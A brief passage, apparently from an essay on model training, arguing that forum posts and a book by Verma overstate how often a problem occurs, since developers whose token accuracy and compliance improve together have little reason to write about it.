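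These reports are also a poor guide to how common the problem is. The forum user posted because the result was puzzling, and Verma chose to write a book about failures. Developers whose token accuracy and compliance rise together have little reason to write about it.
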